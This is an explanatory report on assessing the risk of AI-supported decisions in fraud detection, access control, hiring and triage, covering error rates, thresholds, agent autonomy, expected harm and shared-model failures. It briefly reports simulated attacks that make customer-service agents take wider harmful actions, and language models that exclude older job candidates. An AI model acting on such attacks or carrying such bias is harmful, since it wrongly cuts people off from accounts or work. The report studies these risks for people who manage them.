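# Assessing AI risk decision by decision: errors, who bears them, and whether they can be undone

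## What an AI-supported decision is and how it goes wrong

An AI-supported decision is one whose outcome an AI system shapes through a score, a ranking, a recommendation or an action, whether or not a person signs it off. Many organisations now use AI to sort people and transactions. Banks score payments for signs of fraud, employers rank job applications, health services sort patients by urgency, and security teams withdraw access from accounts with unusual activity. The decision subject is the person or organisation the decision is about.

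Some of these decisions are wrong, as are some decisions people make without AI. Assessing the risk of one means asking four questions: how likely an error is and how bad it would be, who would suffer from it, whether anyone could undo it, and whether anyone would notice it in time. These questions cover the whole decision, not just the AI model, because much of what goes wrong happens before the model runs or after it produces its output.

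### From data to consequence

*De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how a bank might automate its lending. The bank has the transaction records of past customers, only some of whom repaid their loans. A machine-learning algorithm searches those records for patterns associated with repayment. It produces a model, a second algorithm that takes a new applicant's transaction history and returns the probability that the applicant will repay.

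The bank needs a rule to turn the probability into a loan or a refusal. The simplest rule is a threshold, the score above which the organisation acts. If the score measures the risk of default, the bank might refuse everyone above 10 percent. A loan officer may then have to approve the result. The bank sends the money or a letter of refusal, and the applicant buys the van or does without it. The steps are therefore input data, a score or recommendation, a threshold, a human sign-off if there is one, an action and its consequence.

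Four decisions of this kind serve as examples from here on. Three of the people in them are fictional; the job applicant is real.

- **Access.** An engineer at a water company logs in at two in the morning from a hotel abroad to repair a pump controller. Security software gives the login a high risk score and revokes the engineer's access to every company system.
- **Fraud.** A café owner pays a new supplier three times as much as the account has ever sent anyone. The bank's model scores the payment as suspicious, and the bank freezes the account two days before payday.
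- **Hiring.** Derek Mobley is suing Workday, an American company whose software many employers use to process applications. Mobley alleges more than 100 rejections at the screening stage for jobs that matched his qualifications. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court took note of rejection emails that arrived outside business hours and within an hour of an application. No trial has yet tested the allegations.
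- **Triage.** A man of 58 rings a health line with nausea and an aching jaw. The software places him low in the queue. He is having a heart attack.

### False positives, false negatives and the base rate

In each example the AI output works as a flag, and the flag can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a case that the organisation wrongly flags, blocks or rejects. A false negative is a case that it misses, wrongly passes or ranks too low.

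| Decision | What the flag means | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | This login is hostile | The engineer loses access in the middle of a repair | An intruder with a stolen password stays connected |
| Fraud | This payment is fraudulent | The café owner cannot pay the staff | A thief's transfer goes through |
| Hiring | This applicant is unsuitable | An applicant who could do the job never reaches a recruiter | An applicant who cannot do the job gets an interview |
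| Triage | This patient is urgent | A caller with a sprained ankle goes to the front | The man with the heart attack waits |

Which error counts as a false positive depends on what the flag stands for. Some recruiters treat a place on the shortlist as the positive result, which swaps the two errors, so a reported "false positive rate" in hiring means little unless the reader knows which result counts as positive. Triage also differs from the other three examples because the person being assessed is hurt by a false negative rather than a false positive.

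Counting either error requires checking the flag against what happened later. Sexton, a researcher at the University of Warwick, examined 98,946 calls to England's urgent-care telephone service, where staff without clinical training make a first assessment and clinicians make a second, both using digital decision support. The study compared the triage results with callers' emergency department visits and hospital admissions over the next 24 hours. It used sensitivity, the share of truly urgent cases that triage flags, to measure safety, and specificity, the share of non-urgent cases that triage leaves unflagged, to measure efficiency. This comparison is useful but rough, because some people go to an emergency department without needing to and others stay at home when they should go.

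Sensitivity and specificity alone do not settle how far to trust a flag. That depends also on the base rate, the share of all cases in which the thing the flag is meant to detect is really there. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent, and its model flags 90 percent of the fraudulent payments and 1 percent of the honest ones. It flags 90 frauds and 999 honest payments. Only about one flag in twelve is correct, although the model looks accurate by either measure. If 5,000 of the 100,000 payments were fraudulent, the same model would flag 4,500 frauds and 950 honest payments, and more than four flags in five would be correct. In general, with sensitivity *s*, base rate *b* and a share *f* of innocent cases wrongly flagged:

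share of flags that are correct = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value. It falls towards zero as the base rate does, which is a problem because fraud, break-ins and heart attacks are all rare among the cases an organisation sees. *Sequential Clinical Decision Making* (Joyce, 2021) discusses one response that Kessler and colleagues proposed for suicide-prediction models, which is to sort patients in stages so that scarce and often intrusive clinical attention goes to the uncertain cases.

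Another response is to move the threshold, but this reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Suppose the bank with 100 frauds raises its threshold until the model flags 60 percent of frauds and only 0.1 percent of honest payments. The model then flags about 160 payments, 60 of them correctly. The number of honest payments wrongly flagged falls from 999 to about 100, while the number of missed frauds rises from 10 to 40. No threshold removes both errors unless the scores separate the two groups perfectly. Choosing one therefore requires a judgment, which the model cannot supply, about how many errors of one kind to accept in exchange for fewer of the other.

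### From advice to agents

Organisations differ widely in how much of a decision they hand to software. In a model that engineers still use, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separate four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A bank can automate the analysis completely and leave the other functions to its staff.

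The bank could use the café owner's fraud score in several ways. As advice, the score is something an analyst reads alongside the account history and a note of a phone call. In a ranking, it sets the order in which analysts review payments, and they may never reach the bottom of the list. As a default, it triggers a freeze unless an analyst objects. In an automatic decision, it freezes the account with no one involved. An AI agent may do more, since it works through a series of steps with whatever tools the bank has given it. It might search the customer's other accounts, block a card and cancel standing payments.

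*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. An operator directs everything, and the agent helps on request. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads. The agent contacts an approver only when it needs consent or gets stuck, and an observer can do little more than watch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which rates the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, adopts these five levels and calls for stricter governance as autonomy rises.

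Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to act on an intention, which depends on the agent's tools. The water company could let an agent end individual login sessions unsupervised, or it could let the agent delete accounts but require an administrator's consent each time. The first agent would have more autonomy but less agency than the second, so a risk assessment needs to cover both.

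Within one system, some people's cases can also be decided automatically while others go to an official. Under the rules of ETIAS, the European Union's travel authorisation scheme, the system issues an authorisation automatically when its checks produce no hits, and an official handles every application that produces one. Palmiotto's *When Is a Decision Automated?* (2024) gives this example and a similar one from Norway, where the immigration directorate automates only the approvals of certain residence and citizenship applications. Binns and Veale's *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021) examines such processes, in which manual and automatic stages follow one another and affect people in different ways.

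### Influence

Influence is how far the AI output, rather than other evidence or judgment, determines the outcome. It can be large even when a person gives the final approval. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 20 applications and picks five people to interview. The recruiter has approved every interview, but the other 380 applicants were ruled out by the ranking alone. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) uses the case of a recruiter with an AI-generated shortlist to argue that companies should record what a system ranked, filtered, summarised or set as the default, as well as who approved the result.

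Mobley's lawsuit depends partly on what role Workday's tools play in hiring decisions. The court's order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024) quotes Workday's website on "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". Workday later argued that its tools made no employment recommendations. According to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025), the court disagreed at a preliminary stage because the company's own material suggested that the tools sorted candidates into "strong", "good", "fair" and "low". In November 2026 Workday still described itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions" and said that each customer switches on and configures the features, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Both descriptions could be true, because a "low" label has little influence at a firm whose recruiters read every application but determines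 the outcome at a firm whose recruiters never open applications labelled "low".

The British Home Office made a similar defence of a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, saying it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". Palmiotto replies that the sorting determined how much scrutiny each applicant received, and that people of certain nationalities were refused more often and waited longer. The tool was meant to direct scrutiny, and closer scrutiny gives an official more chances to find a reason to refuse, although different refusal rates do not by themselves prove that the tool caused the refusals. The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case.

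An algorithm's influence on a decision is greatest when people cannot change its result, as in Australian aged care. An assessor interviews an older person, enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool and runs it, and the result sets the person's level of home-care funding and place in the queue. The tool is a rules-based algorithm, as Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* explains. That makes it simpler than machine learning, but a fixed rule can determine an outcome as fully as a learned one. The law forbids officials to change the algorithm's classification, although the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) says that officials called "assessment delegates" set it, following criteria in the rules. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a department official told senators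 the delegate's decision is "to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the entries describe the person accurately. Whether or not this arrangement meets legal tests of human involvement, the delegate has no influence over the result once the entries are correct.

### Where errors enter

The aged-care tool also shows how an error can start with the input. Assessors can type free text about a person's circumstances, but the algorithm does not use it, so a need that fits none of the structured questions cannot affect the funding level. It is not known how often this produces a wrong result. At the time of the hearing, the department had finished 181 of about 800 internal reviews and changed 24 decisions, but people who ask for a review are not a random sample. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) notes that the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints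 about the federal government, criticised the tool in October 2026 without testing whether its clinical results were correct.

A score may be worthless even when the input is sound. Palmiotto describes iBorderCtrl, a European research project that tried to detect lies from travellers' faces and would have sent travellers with high scores to border officers for further checks. Critics objected that no evidence supports reading deceit from facial movements. More data of the same kind would not have fixed this problem. Mobley's complaint alleges a more ordinary fault, biased training data, from which a model can learn to repeat past discrimination.

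The objective and the threshold come next. Managers who are used to instructing people often leave things unsaid, and Caetano and colleagues warn that an AI system will not fill the gaps with common sense. A bank that asks only for fewer fraud losses may get a threshold that freezes thousands of honest customers' accounts, because nobody specified that those customers matter too. At the sign-off, a reviewer can approve a wrong flag or overrule a correct one.

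Even a correct score can lead to a bad action. Suppose the model correctly gives the café owner's payment a one-in-twelve chance of being fraudulent. Freezing the whole account is still a poor response when the bank could have held the single payment and telephoned the owner. The Home Office's tool for detecting sham marriages raises the same issue. A red flag could lead to interviews, house visits and a delay of up to seventy days before the wedding, so what happened to an innocent couple depended heavily on what officials did after the flag.

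Some failures of action involve no score. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the Australian government had wrongly cancelled more than 1,000 jobseekers' payments. Brookes reports in *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* that Parliament had changed the law, but the procedures and computer systems had not been updated to match. The software correctly applied an outdated rule. It made no predictions, so a test of predictive accuracy would not have found the error.

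The last step, the consequence, depends on the person as much as on the action. Aged Care Guide (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Australian government announced a priority route to aged-care assessment for people with motor neurone disease, after repeated failures of the assessment tool. The disease destroys muscle function, often within a few years, so a delay that another older person could tolerate may use up much of the time in which home care would have helped.

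## Why the same model carries different risks in different decisions

Rating an AI system as simply safe or dangerous makes little sense because, as the motor neurone case shows, the same software can do far more harm to one person than to another. Risk depends on the kind of decision a model is used for, and one model can be used for many kinds.

### From a score to a harm

Risk depends on how likely something is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. A model only produces a score. Harm starts when a person or a program acts on that score, for example by delaying a payment because of a high fraud score, so a risk assessment has to consider the score and the action together.

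The same model can be more likely to lead to a wrong action in one use than in another. The likelihood depends on how common the predicted outcome is among the cases, what score triggers action, and how much the score influences the decision. If two banks buy the same model, the one whose analysts call customers before acting will freeze fewer innocent customers' accounts than the one whose software freezes accounts automatically.

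The severity of the harm changes too. A high risk score on the engineer's login might trigger a request for a second password, which takes half a minute, or it might cut off the engineer's access to every company system in the middle of a repair. If both likelihood and severity can vary while the model stays the same, we can't judge how risky its use is from the model alone.

Risk belongs to a class of decisions rather than to each single decision. A class is a set of decisions with the same kind of subject, AI output, threshold, action and means of correction. Texting a customer when the score passes 0.9 and freezing the account when the score passes 0.9 are in different classes because the actions differ. When the bank freezes the café owner's account, it does not know whether that freeze is a mistake, only how often freezes of that kind are mistakes. The bank also sets its rules for groups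 of cases, so that is the level at which it can change them.

### The price of a false flag

At ten times the volume, the bank in the earlier example processes 1,000,000 payments, of which 0.1 percent, or 1,000, are fraudulent. Its model still flags 90 percent of the frauds and 1 percent of the genuine payments, producing 900 correct flags and 9,990 false ones. Of the 10,890 flags, 8.3 percent are correct.

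Suppose a flag sends the customer a text message asking for confirmation, and each unnecessary message causes £0.50 worth of nuisance. The 9,990 false flags then cost about £5,000. Suppose instead that a flag freezes the account until an analyst reviews it, and a wrongful freeze costs £200 on average in missed bills, lost business and time on the phone. The same false flags then cost about £2 million. The cost is 400 times as high even though the model, the threshold and the payments are the same.

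The prices are invented, and the more expensive action may still be the right one. A freeze will stop some frauds that a text message would not, because a thief who controls the customer's phone can answer the message. Spread over the 900 frauds that the model flags, the false flags cost £5.55 per fraud with a text message and £2,220 with a freeze, so the freeze has to bring enough extra benefit to cover the difference.

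Risk can also differ between groups of payments that receive the same action. Suppose 50,000 of the million payments are first payments to a new payee, and these include 800 of the 1,000 frauds. For simplicity, assume the model has the same error rates in both groups.

| Class | Payments | Frauds | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags correct | Cost of false freezes per fraud flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
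| First payment to a new payee | 50,000 | 800 | 720 | 492 | 59% | £137 |
| All other payments | 950,000 | 200 | 180 | 9,498 | 1.9% | £10,553 |
| Both together | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% | £2,220 |

A freeze is right more often than not in one group and almost always a mistake in the other, so the combined figure of 8.3 percent doesn't describe either group. In practice, error rates would also differ between the groups, because a first payment to a new payee looks unusual even when it is legitimate. The bank would have to measure the error rates separately for each group.

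### How wide a class should be

Hiring data show how much a broad average can hide. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed pymetrics' records of 3.4 million applicants to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Pymetrics assessed applicants through online games and recommended some of them to employers. Overall, its models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of White applicants. American regulators look more closely when a group's selection rate falls below four fifths of the most selected group's rate, and the pooled figures pass that test.

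Of the individual positions with enough data, 10.6 percent failed the test for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. Those positions received about 26 percent of all applications from Black applicants. An employer or regulator who saw only the pooled figures would have missed these failures.

A class can also be too narrow to measure. The researchers tested a position only if at least 30 applicants had stated their race, which left 772 of the 1,746 positions for the comparison involving Black applicants. Assessors should split a class wherever the action, the people or the base rate clearly differ, as long as each part has enough cases to estimate an error rate.

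### Expected harm and its three factors

Lenders combine likelihood and severity in a standard measure called expected loss. It is the probability that the borrower defaults, multiplied by the amount owed at default and the share of that amount the lender would not recover. A loan of £100,000 with a 2 percent chance of default and a 40 percent loss after default has an expected loss of £800.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt this formula to AI agents. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System and present the monograph as preliminary and as their own view. Their version is:

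expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

The blast radius is how much an action can reach, counted in people, accounts, records or money. The formula's authors built it for agents but also apply it to clinical triage, and it fits the bank's freeze too. Each genuine payment has a 1 percent chance of a false flag, and a wrongful freeze costs £200 and reaches one account, so the expected harm is £2 per payment, or about £2 million for the year's 999,000 genuine payments. If the software also froze two linked business accounts at the same cost each, the expected harm would triple.

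For a single decision, the probability of a harmful action is an error rate. An agent that takes *T* steps, each with a chance *h* of doing harm, has a probability of 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T* of doing harm at least once. With a 1 percent chance per step, twelve steps give a probability of about 11 percent. Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by the share that nobody can recover. Nagaraj and Lee define the recoverable share as the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. If the bank notices 80 percent of wrongful freezes in time and can repair 75 percent of those, it recovers 60 percent of the harm, and the £200 falls to £80. If nobody can undo the harm, the recoverable share is zero, and the monograph has a separate theorem for this case.

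An estimate of the blast radius should cover bad conditions as well as normal ones. Just as a borrower in trouble may draw on a credit line left unused for years, an attacker may use permissions that an agent holds but doesn't normally need.

Multiplying averages can understate the expected harm, because the factors often get worse together. Suppose that on nine days out of ten a bank wrongly flags 0.5 percent of genuine payments, and each resulting freeze costs £100. On the tenth day, just before payday, unusual transfers push the rate to 5.5 percent, and each freeze costs £1,100. Over the ten days, the average rate is 1 percent and the average cost is £200, which suggests an expected harm of £2 per genuine payment. The actual expected harm is £6.50, because most of the wrongful freezes happen on the day when they do the most damage.

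Nagaraj and Lee find the same effect in a simulated group of customer-service agents, where attacks affect 3 percent of sessions. An attack makes harmful actions more likely, repair less likely and the reach of each action wider. Multiplying the averages gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true average loss is $1,775. Almost all of the worst 1 percent of sessions involve an attack.

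The formula also needs a single unit of harm, and often there is none. The paper argues that no defensible exchange rate converts an exposed customer record into a dollar or a breach of the rules, so it keeps a separate figure for each kind of harm. Its numbers are all illustrative, and none comes from a real deployment. The paper calls estimating the three factors from operating data "the hard, unsolved problem". The formula is therefore most useful as a list of what to measure. If an organisation cannot estimate the blast radius of a decision, for example, it knows what information it still needs.

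### When decisions go wrong together

All the calculations so far assume that each decision goes wrong independently of the others. A critic can object that this assumption is false, and that assessing decisions class by class will therefore miss some of the largest risks.

Small risks add up across many decisions, as Shu and Wei (2026) point out in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*. If 10,000 independent decisions each have a one in 10,000 chance of causing a serious loss, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63 percent, and the chance of more than a handful is tiny. Now suppose that all 10,000 decisions depend on one component, which has a one in 10,000 chance of failing and causes a serious loss in every decision if it does. Usually there are no losses, but very occasionally there are 10,000 at once. The expected number of losses is one in both cases,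 so a formula for expected harm does not distinguish them, although an organisation that could absorb one loss might not survive 10,000.

Nagaraj and Lee prove a result about this for a large group of systems that share a model. Each system suffers some harm of its own, unrelated to the others, with an average of *μ*. There is also a probability *p* of a shared failure, such as a faulty update, that costs the average system an amount *M*. The result concerns the average harm per system in the worst outcomes, for instance the worst 5 percent of years. Writing 1 − *τ* for that worst share, and assuming that *p* is no larger than it, the figure approaches the following value as the number of systems grows:

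*Mp* / (1 − *τ*) + *μ*

Suppose a shared failure has a 1 percent chance of happening in a year and costs each system £100,000, while each system's own faults cost £500 a year on average. The average harm per system is £1,500 across all years and £20,500 in the worst 5 percent of years. Without the shared failure, the worst-year average would approach £500 as the number of systems grew, because good and bad luck among separate systems cancel out. The shared failure adds the other £20,000, and adding more systems built on the same model does not reduce that amount.

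In the simulation, a single agent needs a reserve of $2,245 against bad outcomes. The reserve falls to $153 per agent in a group of 256 independent agents, but only to $782 per agent when all 256 share one model. These figures are again illustrative. The theorem establishes that a shared failure sets a minimum level of risk for the group, but not how likely shared failures are or how far a fault in one model spreads in practice to everything built on it.

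Using models from different companies may only partly solve the problem of shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. Some of this agreement may arise simply because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. Even so, models from different suppliers do not necessarily provide independent opinions.

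An organisation that uses one model to check another gets less protection if both tend to miss the same cases. Suppose a bank uses two fraud models, and each misses 100 of the same 1,000 frauds. If their errors are independent, about 10 frauds get past both. If the second model misses half of the frauds that the first one misses, 50 get past both. The bank can measure this overlap by comparing the two models' errors on the same past cases.

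Systems can also fail together without sharing a model. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents that defer to one another more under stress start making the same mistakes, even when their models differ.

### Applicants whom every system rejects

Researchers have studied shared errors most closely in hiring, where they call the widespread use of the same or similar algorithms "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of planting a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) reviews the debate. In an early case described by the writer Cathy O'Neil, one firm after another rejected a job applicant named Kyle Behm. He eventually learned that they were all using the same algorithm, which had apparently marked him down for signs of a mental health condition.

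Kleinberg and Raghavan published the first formal model of the subject in 2021. In it, two firms each hire one person, and each can use either its own algorithm or a somewhat more accurate one that both share. In some conditions, each firm does better with the shared algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two hires are weaker on average than if both firms had used their own. This is because two independent assessments provide more information than one assessment used twice. In 2022, Creel and Hellman argued that a shared algorithm can shut the same people out of a whole field of work, and that this is wrong even if those people belong to no disadvantaged group. Bommasani, Creel and others added that year that the exclusion could reinforce existing social hierarchies.

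The pymetrics records provide data from real hiring, which the debate had largely lacked for several years. The company had 555 models for 1,746 positions, so many positions shared a model. Even the separate models drew on largely the same games, and the company reused an applicant's results for 330 days. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10 percent of people who applied for four positions received no recommendation for any of them. The models turned down about 42 percent of applications overall, so if the decisions had been independent, the share would have been roughly 3 percent. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4 percent received no recommendation, which is also more than chance would predict. This last figure is less certain because only 522 people made exactly ten applications, and 4 percent of them is about 20 people.

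The researchers also ran the models on applications that people had never made, which gave results for 939 applicants on 495 models. Even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of the models. But when the researchers drew positions at random from those an applicant might plausibly have tried, the applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

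It is harder to say how many of these rejections were errors, because the researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were. Competent employers working separately would also agree about some weak candidates, so their decisions would not be independent either. The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, where total rejections were about as common as chance predicts. But the experimenters had deliberately made those applications equally appealing, which removes the main reason for separate employers to agree, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much of the pattern comes from the shared vendor. The records also do not show what employers did with the recommendations, but with more than 2,000 applications per position, they probably read few of the applications the software rejected.

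Experiments with language models can control for the quality of applicants. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten models to choose between pairs of invented candidates in 76 occupations. They tested each model before and after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. The share of excluded candidates rose from 5.6 percent before post-training to 17.3 percent after it.

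Most of this increase was legitimate, because the post-trained models paid more attention to skills and experience and so agreed more often about who was the weaker candidate. But they also excluded 20.1 percent of candidates over 40, compared with 14.5 percent of those under 40, even though the researchers varied apparent age by changing only the graduation date. An employer testing one model might see a modest bias and a clear improvement in judgment, but couldn't see that nine other models had the same bias. The experiment used short synthetic profiles and models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the percentages may not carry over to real recruitment.

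Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with real résumés and language models from 2024. In their simulation, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms chose models at random, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3 percent expected if the firms had decided independently. Every firm was filling the same job, so some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for it.

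### Fixed places and fixed thresholds

Hedden and Raghavan think the worry about exclusion is mostly mistaken. Raghavan co-authored the 2021 model, so his view carries some weight here. Their main argument is that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs and every job gets filled, ten people will be left without one, whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A firm that loses its first choice to a competitor hires the next person on the list, so a rejection from one firm does not imply a rejection from all. A shared algorithm changes which ten people miss out, and the selection may or may not be more unfair than it would be with 90 separate algorithms.

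They accept that the result changes if every firm hires anyone who scores above a fixed threshold. More applicants are then hired when firms use different algorithms, because each algorithm gives them another chance to pass. They don't apply this case to hiring in practice, because it assumes that using different algorithms would create more jobs.

Other decisions, however, normally use a fixed threshold. A bank has no set number of payments to approve, and a company has no set number of employees to let into its systems. If three banks use the same fraud model and all three block the café owner, no other customer is approved instead. The argument about fixed places is therefore a much stronger defense of a shared system in hiring than in fraud or access control. Triage is closer to hiring, because someone is always last in the queue and a shared error determines who.

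In hiring, the pymetrics models used a fixed threshold to decide whom to recommend, and the employers then filled a limited number of posts. A shared screening tool used this way probably has little effect on how many people find work and a larger effect on who does. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that it would keep the same people out for years, because a decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and experience. However, the reuse of game results for 330 days shows that a real system can respond more slowly.

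A shared system also has some advantages. Hedden and Raghavan note that discrimination is easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many. In the simulations by Kim and colleagues, successful applicants got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the top-ranked applicants had offers from every firm and could choose. Applying widely also mattered less, which helps people who have little time to apply. Submitting thirty applications instead of one made success about seven times as likely when firms ranked people independently, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model.

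The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find most persuasive is about learning. A system that always picks the candidates who look best on current evidence gathers no evidence about the people it passes over, so if it undervalues someone at the start, the mistake may never be corrected. Separate systems with separate records make different early mistakes, and in their simulations such systems, taken together, were more likely to identify the better option. A false rejection can therefore persist, and under a shared system it persists wherever that system is used.

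### What to assess at each level

The objection leaves the case for assessing classes of decisions standing, but it shows that the class is not the only level that matters.

Assessing a single decision means looking for facts that make the class average misleading. For example, the café owner has to pay staff in two days, and the engineer is halfway through a repair. A bank can't fully assess each of a million payments, but it can list such facts in advance and have its staff or software check for them before a freeze takes effect.

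Assessors should measure most of the factors for each class of decisions: the base rate, both error rates, the harm done when the action is wrong, how many people the action reaches and how much of the harm can be repaired. They should assess a bad day as well as an average one, since the factors tend to worsen together. They also have to repeat the assessment whenever the action changes. A bank that starts freezing accounts instead of sending text messages has created a new class of decisions, even if the model is unchanged.

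Assessing risk across organisations means asking who else relies on the same model, vendor or data, whether they are all rejecting the same people, and what a single faulty update would do. An employer cannot answer these questions alone, because it sees only its own rejections. A vendor can answer them for its own customers, and an employer can ask for the figures before signing a contract. Information covering more than one vendor is scattered. New York City requires audits of hiring algorithms, but Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's own worked example appears to merge data from different positions and employers, which would hide differences of the kind they found. Bone and colleagues want regulators to run a standard test on many firms' systems and compare the results, since no firm could detect a shared bias by auditing itself.

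## Who bears the cost of a wrong decision

A bias can go unnoticed for years when the people it hurts don't run the system. The bank in the earlier example has the same problem on a small scale. It decides how many accounts to freeze, but nearly all of the £200 cost of a wrongful freeze falls on the customer, and the bank loses only a little staff time.

### The parties

The person the decision is about usually loses first, but others in the same queue or pool can lose too. If triage software sends a caller with a sprained ankle to the front, everyone behind that caller waits longer. Some people gain from an error, such as an applicant who gets an interview because the software screened out someone better. Front-line staff take the angry calls and sometimes the blame. An insurer pays only for losses or claims that the policy covers, so a cyber insurer will hear about a break-in but probably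 not about an engineer who could not log in.

| Decision | Who pays for a false positive | Who pays for a false negative |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The engineer, the water company waiting for its repair, and perhaps households without water | The water company, the people whose data the intruder takes, and the cyber insurer |
| Fraud | The café owner, the staff waiting for wages and the unpaid supplier; the bank pays for an analyst's time | The bank if it refunds the loss, otherwise the customer |
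| Hiring | The applicant; the employer loses a good worker without knowing it | The employer, which wastes an interview or makes a bad hire, and the applicant who would have had that interview |
| Triage | Callers further down the queue, and the clinicians whose time the call takes up | The patient and the patient's family; the health service or its insurer if there is a claim |

The vendor does not appear in the table. Its main risk is losing customers, unless a contract or a court makes it pay. Customers leave only over errors they notice.

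An organisation that counts only its own losses will miss much of the harm a wrong decision causes. For this reason, Shift Project's *Business Model Red Flags*, a guide for company leaders, lists risks to people separately from risks to the business. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Potential Harms of Automated Decision-making* also separates harms that civil rights law forbids from those that are unfair but usually legal. For example, filtering job applicants by how close they live to work can exclude people of colour without any mention of race. People harmed in ways the law allows normally have nobody to claim compensation from.

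### The cheapest threshold

How much these omissions matter depends on the threshold, and a short calculation shows by how much they can move it. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *F* the cost of a false positive and *N* the cost of a false negative. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If the bank freezes the account, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. If it lets the payment through, the expected cost is *pN*. Freezing is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pN*, which is the same as:

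*p* > *F* / (*F* + *N*)

Suppose a wrongful freeze costs the bank £5 in staff time and a missed fraud costs it £500. The bank minimises its own expected cost by freezing when the probability of fraud is above 5 / 505, or about 1 percent. Counting the customer's £200 loss from a wrongful freeze as well raises the threshold to 205 / 705, or about 29 percent.

The café owner's payment had a one-in-twelve chance of being fraudulent, which lies between the two thresholds. When the bank freezes accounts at that level of risk, each freeze saves it an average of about £42 in fraud and costs it a little under £5 in mistakes, a gain of £37. Customers lose an average of £183 per freeze, so the bank and its customers together are £146 worse off.

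The 29 percent threshold is an average. With wages due in two days, a freeze might cost the café owner £3,000, which would raise the threshold for that account to 86 percent. A freeze may also prevent only part of the loss, because a thief may have already moved some of the money. If it saves only half of the £500, the overall threshold rises from 29 to 45 percent. The formula also treats a pound lost by a customer as equal to a pound lost by the bank, although losing £200 matters far more to a customer with £300 in the account. Giving customers' losses extra weight would raise the threshold further.

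### Do organisations flag too many people?

The bank above chooses its own threshold and loses a lot from missed cases but little from wrongful flags, so it flags more people than it should. Critics of automated decisions can extend this reasoning to organisations in general, but it does not hold everywhere, because the losses fall differently in other decisions.

A bank that does not have to refund fraud victims might lose only £5 in paperwork when it misses a fraud. Its cheapest threshold for freezing an account is then 5 / 10, or 50 percent, far above the 29 percent that is cheapest for everyone combined. The bank therefore freezes too few accounts, and fraud victims bear the loss. Requiring refunds would protect victims, but it would also give banks a reason to freeze more innocent customers' accounts.

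The water company bears the losses from both kinds of error, since the idle engineer and the broken pump are its own. It may still flag too much if the security team answers for break-ins and another department answers for the pump. In triage, a health line that fears claims over missed heart attacks has a reason to mark more calls as urgent, which makes the callers behind them wait longer. In hiring, an employer loses very little by rejecting a good applicant when hundreds of others have applied. But the number of interview slots is fixed, so the formula barely affects how many people the employer turns away.

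Outside pressure could make an organisation take other people's losses into account. Concern for its reputation gives a bank some reason to be careful, because a customer whose account is frozen knows about it and can tell others. Reputation protects job applicants much less, because they often hear nothing or get a standard rejection. Competition also gives limited protection. The café owner can change banks, but not before payday, and changing won't help if the next bank uses the same fraud model. An employer doesn't lose a sale when it rejects an applicant, because the applicant was never a customer.

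Regulators can use fines to make either a missed case or a wrongful rejection more expensive, by penalizing organizations for letting criminal money through or for discrimination, respectively. New York City's law on hiring algorithms carries penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). But an employer can commission the audit the law requires and still reject suitable people.

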